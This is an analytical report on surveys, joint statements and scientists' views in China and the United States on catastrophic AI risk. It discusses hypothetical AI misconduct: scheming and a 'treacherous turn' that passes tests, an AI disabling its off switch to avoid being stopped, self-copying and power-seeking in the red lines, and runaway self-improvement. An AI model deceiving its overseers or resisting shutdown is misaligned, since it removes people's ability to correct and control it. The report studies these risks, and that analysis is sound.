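The Chinese question was also about strong AI itself, so a respondent could call it dangerous while doubting that anyone will ever build it. The same doubt would lower a respondent's answers to the AI Impacts extinction questions.

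If people answered sincerely, the 68% means that most of this sample did not think the risk was zero. A "yes" can't be converted into a probability, but a survey that collects probabilities lets an analyst count how many answers lie above 1%, 10% or any other threshold. A fair comparison would require asking researchers in China for probabilities, or asking researchers in America the question that Zeng and Sun used.

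### The 2023 survey on pausing AI development

Zeng and Sun's group ran a survey on AI policy in the spring of 2023. It asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that the letter was published on 29 March and that 566 people across most Chinese provinces had answered the anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April.

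Opinion split roughly into thirds. Of the respondents, 27.39% supported the proposed pause, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. A further 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% did not believe that it would work. This last group makes the result hard to interpret as a measure of concern, because a person who is terrified of AI may still think that laboratories would ignore a pause or that rivals would exploit it. Some respondents wrote that truly stopping was impossible and that the call was "just a show". Others opposed it because they thought large models were overrated, which is much stronger evidence that they weren't worried.

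People who worked on large models were more likely to oppose the pause, with 45.71% against it. This percentage fits 32 out of 70 people, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. If that is the right count, about 28% of the other respondents were opposed, and the 17-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. Among AI researchers generally, including those working on large models, more than 24% supported the pause. A pause would have interrupted the large-model researchers' own work, so their opposition may reflect their interests as well as their knowledge.

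The next question was whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, and 90.81% of respondents said yes. Support was 81.43% among people who worked on large models (57 of the same 70, if that count is right) and 93.22% among other AI and machine-learning professionals. Even among those who opposed the pause, 82.66% agreed.

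The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence concludes that most people working on large models see mandatory frameworks, rather than a pause, as the way to deal with the risks. That is plausible, but the question was easy to agree with because it did not describe what a framework would require, what it would cost or which dangers it would cover. Someone worried only about biased decisions on welfare payments and someone worried about extinction could both say yes. Asking whether a developer should have to withhold a profitable model that fails a safety test would have revealed more.

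In written comments, supporters of a pause mentioned the opacity of large models, loss of control, misuse and threats to human existence, and some feared that regulators could not keep up with development. Opponents often said that China needed development and governance together. Across the whole sample, 86.04% expected large models to have a very or somewhat positive effect on society. As in 2021, people outside AI were more concerned. Psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most likely to expect a negative effect, at 23.52%.

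### The 2024 survey of students in Beijing

Corvino and Li polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities, between 18 and 20 April 2024. Some of the students will become AI researchers or officials, but none were experts at the time. The researchers recruited them through online forums open only to current students, paid each a small sum, and asked for their university and WeChat ID to screen out outsiders and bots.

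The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on the list, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. US adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them a nearly identical question the year before, so the students' ranking does not by itself show that Chinese respondents are less concerned than Americans.

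On a separate question, only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. In a YouGov poll of American adults with similar wording, 44% called this very or somewhat likely. The apparent national difference is hard to interpret because the polls used different answer scales, took place about a year apart, and compared students at elite Chinese universities with the general American public. Rethink Priorities got lower American estimates than YouGov when it asked about extinction within a fixed number of years.

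The gap between 17% of these students and 68% of the 2021 respondents is even wider, though both samples were Chinese. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, whereas the students were asked about "machines with AI", and only half of them thought that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. The students could also choose a neutral answer, and 18.97% did. Some of the gap may be a real difference between the two groups. But because two surveys in one country can differ by fifty points on what sounds like the same question, a gap of that size between an American survey and a Chinese one would not by itself show that people in the two countries disagree.

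The students' answers changed again when Corvino and Li asked them to rank seven risks of AI. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices (26.64%), followed by existential risk. When the full rankings were combined, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. Students who thought extinction by AI unlikely compared with nuclear war could still rank it among the more worrying risks of AI.

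Among the students, 43.29% opposed a worldwide six-month pause in developing large-scale AI and 35.16% supported one, but 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When given the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7% disagreed and 25.68% agreed. Most of those who disagreed probably thought cooperation was necessary, although someone who expected AI to be unsafe either way would also have disagreed.

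Corvino and Li warn that students may have been wary of giving politically unwelcome answers, particularly on regulation and cooperation, where the majority view matched the government's. Payments were linked to WeChat accounts, which probably made this more likely. But they point out that American support for regulation is also high. Fear of repercussions is a less obvious explanation for the answers about extinction, since the government had no clear position for students to echo.

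### The lack of a recent survey of Chinese AI researchers

There appears to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 of AI researchers in China, in English or Chinese, although a poll in the Chinese technology press could have gone unnoticed abroad. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which covers the subject closely, ran headlines between May and October 2026 on new regulations, model tests, open-weight models and talks with the United States, but none on a survey of researchers.

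Newer polls are not surveys of researchers in China. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports that 69% of the Chinese public sees more benefit than risk in AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

The best figures for people working in AI in China come from about 300 respondents in 2021 and perhaps 70 large-model specialists in 2023, and neither group gave a probability. The debate in China has changed since then. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Without a newer survey, nobody can tell whether researchers' opinions have shifted in the same direction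 or how many share the views that prominent colleagues have since expressed.

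## Chinese and American signatures on joint warnings

Since 2023, some of China's best-known AI scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk alongside American colleagues. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western colleagues' concern about extreme risks. The signatures show that the scientists who signed do share it. But some of the statements make one cautious claim and others demand a ban, so signers of different statements may have endorsed very different positions.

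### The statements of 2023

In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute also asked governments to step in if AI laboratories refused to pause. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and, in China, Zeng Yi, whose research group polled Chinese opinion on the letter. Anyone could submit a name online, and the early list included several fake signatures, one of them in Xi Jinping's name. The letter gave several reasons for a pause, including propaganda and lost jobs, so signatories did not necessarily fear extinction.

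In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the United States, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi in China. The statement proposes no policy, so signing it did not commit the head of an AI company to change how the company operated.

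The IDAIS meetings began that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They are a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one with Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, gives the meeting's statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. Four of them worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Those working in the United States included Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT.

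In the English version of the text, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version has 将 ("will") in place of "may", so it presents the risk as certain, though of unstated size, while the English leaves open the possibility that there is none. Developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems are safe in the English version, but "must" (必须) do so in the Chinese. In both, the signatories ask for compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line.

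### Red lines and safety cases in 2024

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and named five things that no AI system should do. IDAIS lists 24 signatories, 13 of whom worked in China. Besides professors, these 13 included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance; Huang Tiejun of BAAI; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

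That May, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Its 25 authors included Russell and Song in the United States, and Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the international relations professor Gao Qiqi in China. They argued that unchecked AI development could end in human extinction, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Co-authoring the paper meant endorsing its reasoning as well as its conclusion, which is more than signing a one-sentence statement requires.

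In Venice that September, scientists from both countries agreed that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require the developer of a highly capable model to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe, before deploying it. The signatories also wanted research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about its AI systems. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, both signed.

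### Statements since 2025

In July 2025 the dialogue moved to Shanghai and focused mainly on deception by AI systems. The signatories asked for safety checks by developers, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories included researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Musk's company xAI.

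Two months later, during the United Nations General Assembly, three non-profits and research centres launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The most prominent signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The call's *Individual Signatories* also lists Huang, Tang and three other people in China in the initial group. Members of the public joined later, including a teacher at Guizhou Normal University.

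The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 makes the strongest demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as did Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

The latest IDAIS statement, from London in April 2026, focuses on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predict that within a year, people with minimal resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expect biological misuse to follow, and list loss of control among the later risks. The two versions again differ, this time on what is at stake, which is "trillions of dollars and millions of lives"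 in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell among the signatories.

| Statement | What signatories agreed to | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should pause the largest training runs for six months | Zeng and others | Russell, Musk and others |
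| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and others | Russell, Altman, Amodei and others |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | AI may pose an existential risk; governments should register and audit powerful models | 4 people | Russell, Song, Tegmark and others |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | AI may pose catastrophic or existential risks; no system should cross five red lines | 13 people | Russell, Song and others |
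| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Unchecked AI could lead to extinction; safety research needs far more money | 4 authors | Russell, Song and others |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | Developers should have to make a safety case for highly capable models | 12 people | Russell, Bowman and others |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine human control; the world needs verifiable red lines | 15 people | Russell, Hendrycks, Tegmark and others |
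| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | 9 initial signatories | Russell, Pachocki and others |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until two conditions are met | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Russell, Wozniak and others |
| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | States should cooperate to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Russell and others |

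### How many different people signed

The lists for the first four IDAIS meetings and the initial list for the Red Lines call contain 53 signatures from 27 people working in mainland China. Roughly 20 of the 27 are scientists or engineers, and the others are mainly policy scholars, with one investor and one former diplomat. The *Science* paper's four Chinese authors are all among the 27.

Counting Chinese signatories by workplace leaves out Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed three of the IDAIS statements, and Song, who was born in China and works in California.

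These seven people signed most often or hold especially senior positions:

| | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Red Lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Zeng Yi | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| Xue Lan | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
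| Fu Ying | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Huang Tiejun | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |

Zhang Ya-Qin's Venice signature is uncertain. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the American research group FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory, but IDAIS names him as a participant and not as a signatory. Without him, the total falls to 52 signatures.

These seven people account for about half of the signatures, while 13 of the 27 signed only once. At least eight of the 27 hold posts at Tsinghua. So ten statements with Chinese signatures are much weaker evidence than statements from ten separate groups of Chinese scientists would be. The Western signatures are just as repetitive, since Russell and Bengio signed all ten statements.

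The range of Chinese signatories is widening, though. Ten of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed in Beijing, and they included two staff members of a government-affiliated research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), another joint text, also lists people from Huawei and Ant Group, although taking part in a technical consensus does not necessarily mean endorsing a warning about extinction.

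### What different wordings commit people to

Someone who signs a statement that "AI may pose an existential risk" could assign almost any probability to that risk, as could someone who answered "yes" in Zeng and Sun's survey. A signature shows only that the signer considers the danger possible and worth mentioning.

Signing a call for more safety research is a slightly stronger commitment than signing a warning alone, because someone has to pay for the research. But a person who thinks the risk is small might still support it as an inexpensive precaution, or because they run a laboratory. Support for spending a third of all AI research money on safety, as the *Science* paper proposes, is much better evidence that a signatory takes the risk seriously, since the money would have to come from work on making systems more capable.

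Supporting red lines in general is easier than supporting a specific one. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines deliberately left the specifics open. Their *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* explains that the campaign does not focus on endorsing particular red lines. Their examples range from nuclear command to mass surveillance and children's safety. One signatory may have had escaped AI systems in mind and another social scoring.

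The superintelligence statement is the only one of the ten that asks for an indefinite halt to a line of research. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, accepting that a country might have to forgo the benefits of superintelligence for years, which is some evidence about their priorities. But someone who refused to sign may consider extinction just as likely and expect rivals to cheat.

### The Beijing and Shanghai texts compared

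The 2024 Beijing and 2025 Shanghai statements come from the same series and share some vocabulary, but a reasonable person could sign either one and refuse the other.

The Beijing warning is a cautious forecast about "our lifetimes". In Shanghai, the signatories added that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interprets this change as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, was a signatory.

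The Shanghai claim is harder to sign because experiments can contradict it. Suppose a researcher thinks AI models disable oversight in laboratory tests only because the testers told them to reach a goal at all costs. She would have to reject the word "propensity" and could not sign in Shanghai, but she could still sign in Beijing if she expects much more capable systems to escape human control in 2050. A colleague who accepts the test results but thinks engineers will fix the problem long before it threatens humanity might sign only in Shanghai.

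On rules, the Beijing text is the more specific of the two. It contains these five red lines:

- No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power "unduly".
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses.
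- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Engineers could test the line on copying fairly directly, by giving a model access to computers and seeing whether it can reproduce itself, but testing the line on power would first require deciding how much power is undue. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and countries could bar products from places that don't enforce the lines.

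In Shanghai the scientists asked the international community to set red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They described the lines as actions that AI must never take. A model that can copy itself but never does so would comply with a rule of this kind but break the first Beijing rule. The Shanghai signatories therefore accepted a looser standard on this point, although they also accepted a stronger factual claim.

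Only five of the 13 people in China who signed in Beijing also signed in Shanghai: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu and Tian Tian, the head of RealAI. The change therefore does not show that the same group became more worried.

### The people who did not sign

A list of signatories doesn't show how many people the organisers asked. If they approached 30 prominent people in China and 27 signed, concern is almost universal in that group. The same 27 signatures could also come from 300 requests, which would mean that about nine in ten people declined or never answered. Neither response rate would measure concern among the thousands of researchers whom nobody asked.

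The organisers also choose whom to approach. IDAIS selects the experts it gathers, and the Red Lines campaign invited people "of significant standing or achievement". Two of the four founders of IDAIS work at Tsinghua, which helps explain why the university appears so often. In Shanghai, five of the 15 Chinese signatories came from the two local institutions that helped host the event. Some of them may have signed partly because their director was present.

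A missing name is no better as evidence of disagreement. Zeng and Huang are not on the Shanghai list, but both signed the Red Lines call two months later. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not on the list either, although he took part in the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory helped host. He may have objected to a sentence or thought that the head of a state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, is on none of the five lists, but according to Concordia AI, he warned that self-improving AI could move beyond human control.

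The lists show that about 20 technical experts in China, some of them very senior, have publicly endorsed at least one warning about severe risks from AI. This refutes the claim that only Westerners worry about such risks. But the lists don't show whether people with these concerns make up 2% or 60% of the Chinese AI community, and the American signatures have the same limitation.

### Do signatories write for a foreign audience?

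A sceptic can argue that a Chinese scientist loses little by signing and gains invitations, prestige and useful contacts abroad. Several of the most frequent signatories have a diplomatic role. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises its government, and names Yao, Xue and Fu among its key figures. Chinese officials also seem to have welcomed the dialogues, which would make signing less of a political risk. IDAIS reports that they "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* treats the officials' attendance as a sign of official support.

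Several signatories have repeated the warnings to Chinese audiences, which is the usual reply to the suspicion that they signed to impress foreigners. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute published both the Venice and the London warnings on its Chinese-language site. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) told Chinese readers that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. Jin's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports an interview in which Yao called for stronger safety governance because AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. The Oxford statement is also more alarming in Chinese than in English. That would be an unlikely choice for people who wanted to impress foreigners and reassure readers at home, though the translator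 may just have been careless.

This reply answers the charge that the warnings are meant only for foreign audiences. Chinese scientists may still sign to gain status, since a photograph with Bengio and Russell can bring them prestige at home. American signatures have similar problems. When Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement, they were also telling investors and customers how powerful their technology might become.

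Signing is more convincing when it commits people to supporting measures that would hurt them or their colleagues than when they only agree that AI "may pose" a risk. Zhang Peng and Li Hang endorsed the Beijing demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which would have been expensive for Zhipu AI and ByteDance. In London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin supported delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models. However, none of the statements bound a company to anything, and nobody enforces the promises.

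### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, a day after the first IDAIS statement came out, governments endorsed a milder text at the British AI Safety Summit. According to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, the United States and China were among its 29 signatories. The Institute of Export & International Trade quotes the declaration's central warning, that AI has the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and reports that the signatories promised to cooperate and share information.

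The scientists had written about existential risk and asked for compulsory registration and shutdown procedures. In the declaration, the governments mentioned catastrophe but not extinction, and left regulation to each country. Diplomats need wording that every delegation can accept, so the declaration shows the least that the two governments would say together. Officials could have advised signing it whether they considered extinction likely or absurd.

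A government's signature carries weight that an expert's lacks. Yao can change his mind without consulting anyone, whereas a state that backs away from the Bletchley Declaration has to explain itself to 28 other signatories. Governments can also turn what they sign into law. But the declaration was not binding. Nor are the two kinds of signature independent evidence, because unofficial meetings such as those at Ditchley and in Beijing informed later official negotiations, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

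Official priorities have since moved further from those of the experts who signed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations for a 2026 international meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups of participants put safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. At the meeting, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

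## What leading scientists in the two countries have said and written

Scientists often explain in their own writing and remarks why they accept a warning, which their signatures don't show. In both countries, some scientists expect that machines that surpass people will escape human control, and others think such machines are far off or would have no reason to escape.

### The 2021 paper on the risks of AGI

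Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, was writing about machines that surpass people years before ChatGPT. In a 2015 article, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes, he hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, while admitting that people might meet devils instead of angels. Six years later, he and six colleagues examined the dangers in detail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, describe three sources of risk:

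- Opaque models. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, nobody can confirm what goal it is pursuing.
- Unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket once failed because its software produced a number too large for the hardware to store.
- "Uncontrollability of consciousness". An AGI that develops itself may stop obeying people.

The last of these leads most directly to loss of control. People can control the first version of a self-developing system, but that system may then design the rules for its own further development more efficiently than people could. Each improved version is better at making the next one, until people no longer understand the system. The paper concludes that such an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. It recommends that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

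Liu and colleagues also doubt that testing would reveal the danger in time. They compare people and an AGI to an employer and an employee with different interests. An AGI could adapt its behaviour to its situation, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. They call this problem the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

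The paper uses "consciousness" loosely, in one passage for something researchers should develop and in another for what makes AGI dangerous. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that the dangerous kind resembles what English-speaking researchers call scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge. A machine could presumably scheme without inner experience, so the argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious.

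The paper is good evidence that some senior Chinese scientists took extinction-level arguments seriously in 2021, but not that they reached those arguments independently. It cites Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. Liu and colleagues also don't present their concern as typical. They complain that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI.

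### Doubts that dangerous AI is near

The same paper summarises the views of Chinese scientists who were less enthusiastic about AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua had written in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take decades because the basic problems were still mathematical. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, reported that mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a goal and advised against actively working on it. Liu and colleagues report that this advice rested on "various concerns", so at least some of the people who gave it may have thought AGI was dangerous.

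Yao and Zhang (2024), two policy scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that existential risk depends on someone achieving AGI or superintelligence, and that obstacles to achieving either remain. They still recommend stronger governance and technical safeguards.

The best-known doubter based in America is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and Turing Award winner. He considers large language models, which learn mainly from text, a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. According to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), his reasons are that these models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. He proposes giving machines a "world model" that predicts the result of each possible action. He thinks a machine could use these predictions to plan (Brown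 University, 2026).

LeCun's argument is reassuring about only one kind of AI. If his own research succeeds, it will produce machines that can plan, which is the ability that worries people like Huang. His description of language models also looks too sweeping as of late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. It is hard to write software on that scale without any planning, although the figure does not prove that language models will reach human-level intelligence in every area.

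Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese investor and scientist who was BAAI's founding chairman, is one of the sharper critics of LeCun, a professor based in the United States. At a Beijing panel in March 2024, translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), Zhang was asked about LeCun's view that training on text alone cannot reach human intelligence. He replied that people who expect the current approach to hit its limits soon are "not real practitioners". Li Hang, a researcher at ByteDance, took a position between the two. He thought large models were heading in the right direction but might never reproduce some aspects of human intelligence.

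Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for doubt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, as electricity did. Hospitals, banks and governments have to test new tools and reorganise around them, so a laboratory breakthrough does not quickly lead to power over the world. This argument could hold even if researchers soon solved the mathematics, which Xu doubted they would.

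### Whether AI could have aims of its own

At the Beijing panel, Li said that AI could basically do any task people can define clearly and score. But he thought emotion, creativity and free will were "life phenomena", not tasks, and he did not expect AI to match people in these within ten or twenty years. Zhang Hongjiang disagreed about emotion, which he compared to a reward function, the score a machine learns to maximise. He said a machine might learn to simulate emotion if it had enough data.

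LeCun has made much the same argument as Li. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the human urge to survive and dominate came from evolution, and that machines, which did not evolve, would not get it from intelligence alone. Neither argument rules out a machine that harms people while pursuing a goal they gave it. Li signed the Beijing statement on red lines the same month he made his argument, and he may have been worried about machines without free will or about people who misuse them.

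Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". He has also argued that people lost control well before any machine had aims of its own. In a 2022 speech, he said scientists used to expect this only once robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks, which even their designers can't fully explain or predict. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control doesn't cover an unpredictable program that people can switch off. Zhang's immediate examples were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

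He has also said that people cannot make machines more intelligent while keeping them completely obedient, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, an AGI that serves people passively, as Liu and colleagues propose, would be less capable.

### Whether AI would resist correction

Stuart Russell of Berkeley argues that a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no consciousness or instinct to survive. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it is off. In 2023 testimony to the US Senate that Wasil and Durgin quote, Yoshua Bengio similarly warned of an AI with a goal that "includes or implies" preserving its own agency, which would amount to a goal of survival.

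Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity scientist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. He expects the same behaviour as Russell and Bengio do, but his reasoning starts from systems that have evolved to the point of needing to defend themselves, while Russell argues that an ordinary goal is enough to cause this behaviour.

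Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants. He asks why it should treat humanity kindly when humanity does not treat other living things kindly, and says the biggest bottleneck to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI". He also told the UN Security Council that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Russell sees the main problem as how engineers specify goals, but for Zeng better engineering alone would not solve it, because the problem is also how people behave.

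Russell's solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks that a planned action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance of costing 20. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the owner decide. If the owner would stop only the harmful action, the expected results are:

- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
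- Let the owner decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best by leaving the owner in charge. But if it becomes certain that the action is good, it expects 10 points whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by keeping the off switch working. If it thinks the owner might stop it by mistake, it even has a reason to disable the switch. Like Russell's proposal, the Chinese paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI systems to keep revising their understanding of human values instead of treating it as settled.

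Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody would give an untested system control over anything important. They say it would first have to prove reliable where mistakes matter less, and developers would notice dangerous behaviour there. Liu and colleagues' comparison with an employee is in effect a reply, because a system that recognises it is on probation can behave well until someone promotes it. Ordinary tests can't settle this, since a safe system and a scheming one would both pass. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua expects scheming to become common. MIRI quotes his warning from June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough.

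### Whether AI will rapidly improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, raised the subject in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement, would develop faster once it ran its own training, and could then "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

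Amodei made almost the same argument in November 2026. He wrote that if AI builds successive generations of leading models with too little supervision, their abilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei considered this a reason to keep people meaningfully involved. Amodei has direct influence over the process he describes, whereas Zheng spoke as an outside scientist. Zheng added that competition between companies or countries to deploy AI quickly would probably weaken human oversight.

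Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also emphasises competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, warns that a state racing to automate AI research could lose control of the result or gain dominance over its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten sabotage to prevent either outcome. Zheng fears that competition will weaken oversight, while Hendrycks and his co-authors also think fear of sabotage could hold the competitors back.

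How fast AI could improve itself depends on which parts of research it can speed up. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and ten generations take just under 24 months. Now suppose that four of the first 12 months go on building data centres and running experiments that AI can't speed up. Only the other eight months shrink, so the first four generations take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, and later ones still take at least four months each. Ten generations then take about 56 months, assuming the same improvement in AI's research skills. People who expect many such delays have less reason to fear a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, though 56 months might still be too short for laws and safety research to catch up.

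### Whether safety research can keep pace

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the Chinese scientist most associated with catastrophic AI risk. He and his co-authors proposed the AI-45° Law, a guideline that developers should improve AI's safety at the same rate as its capability. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, such progress follows a 45-degree line. They allow some deviation from the line but think that safety currently lags far behind.

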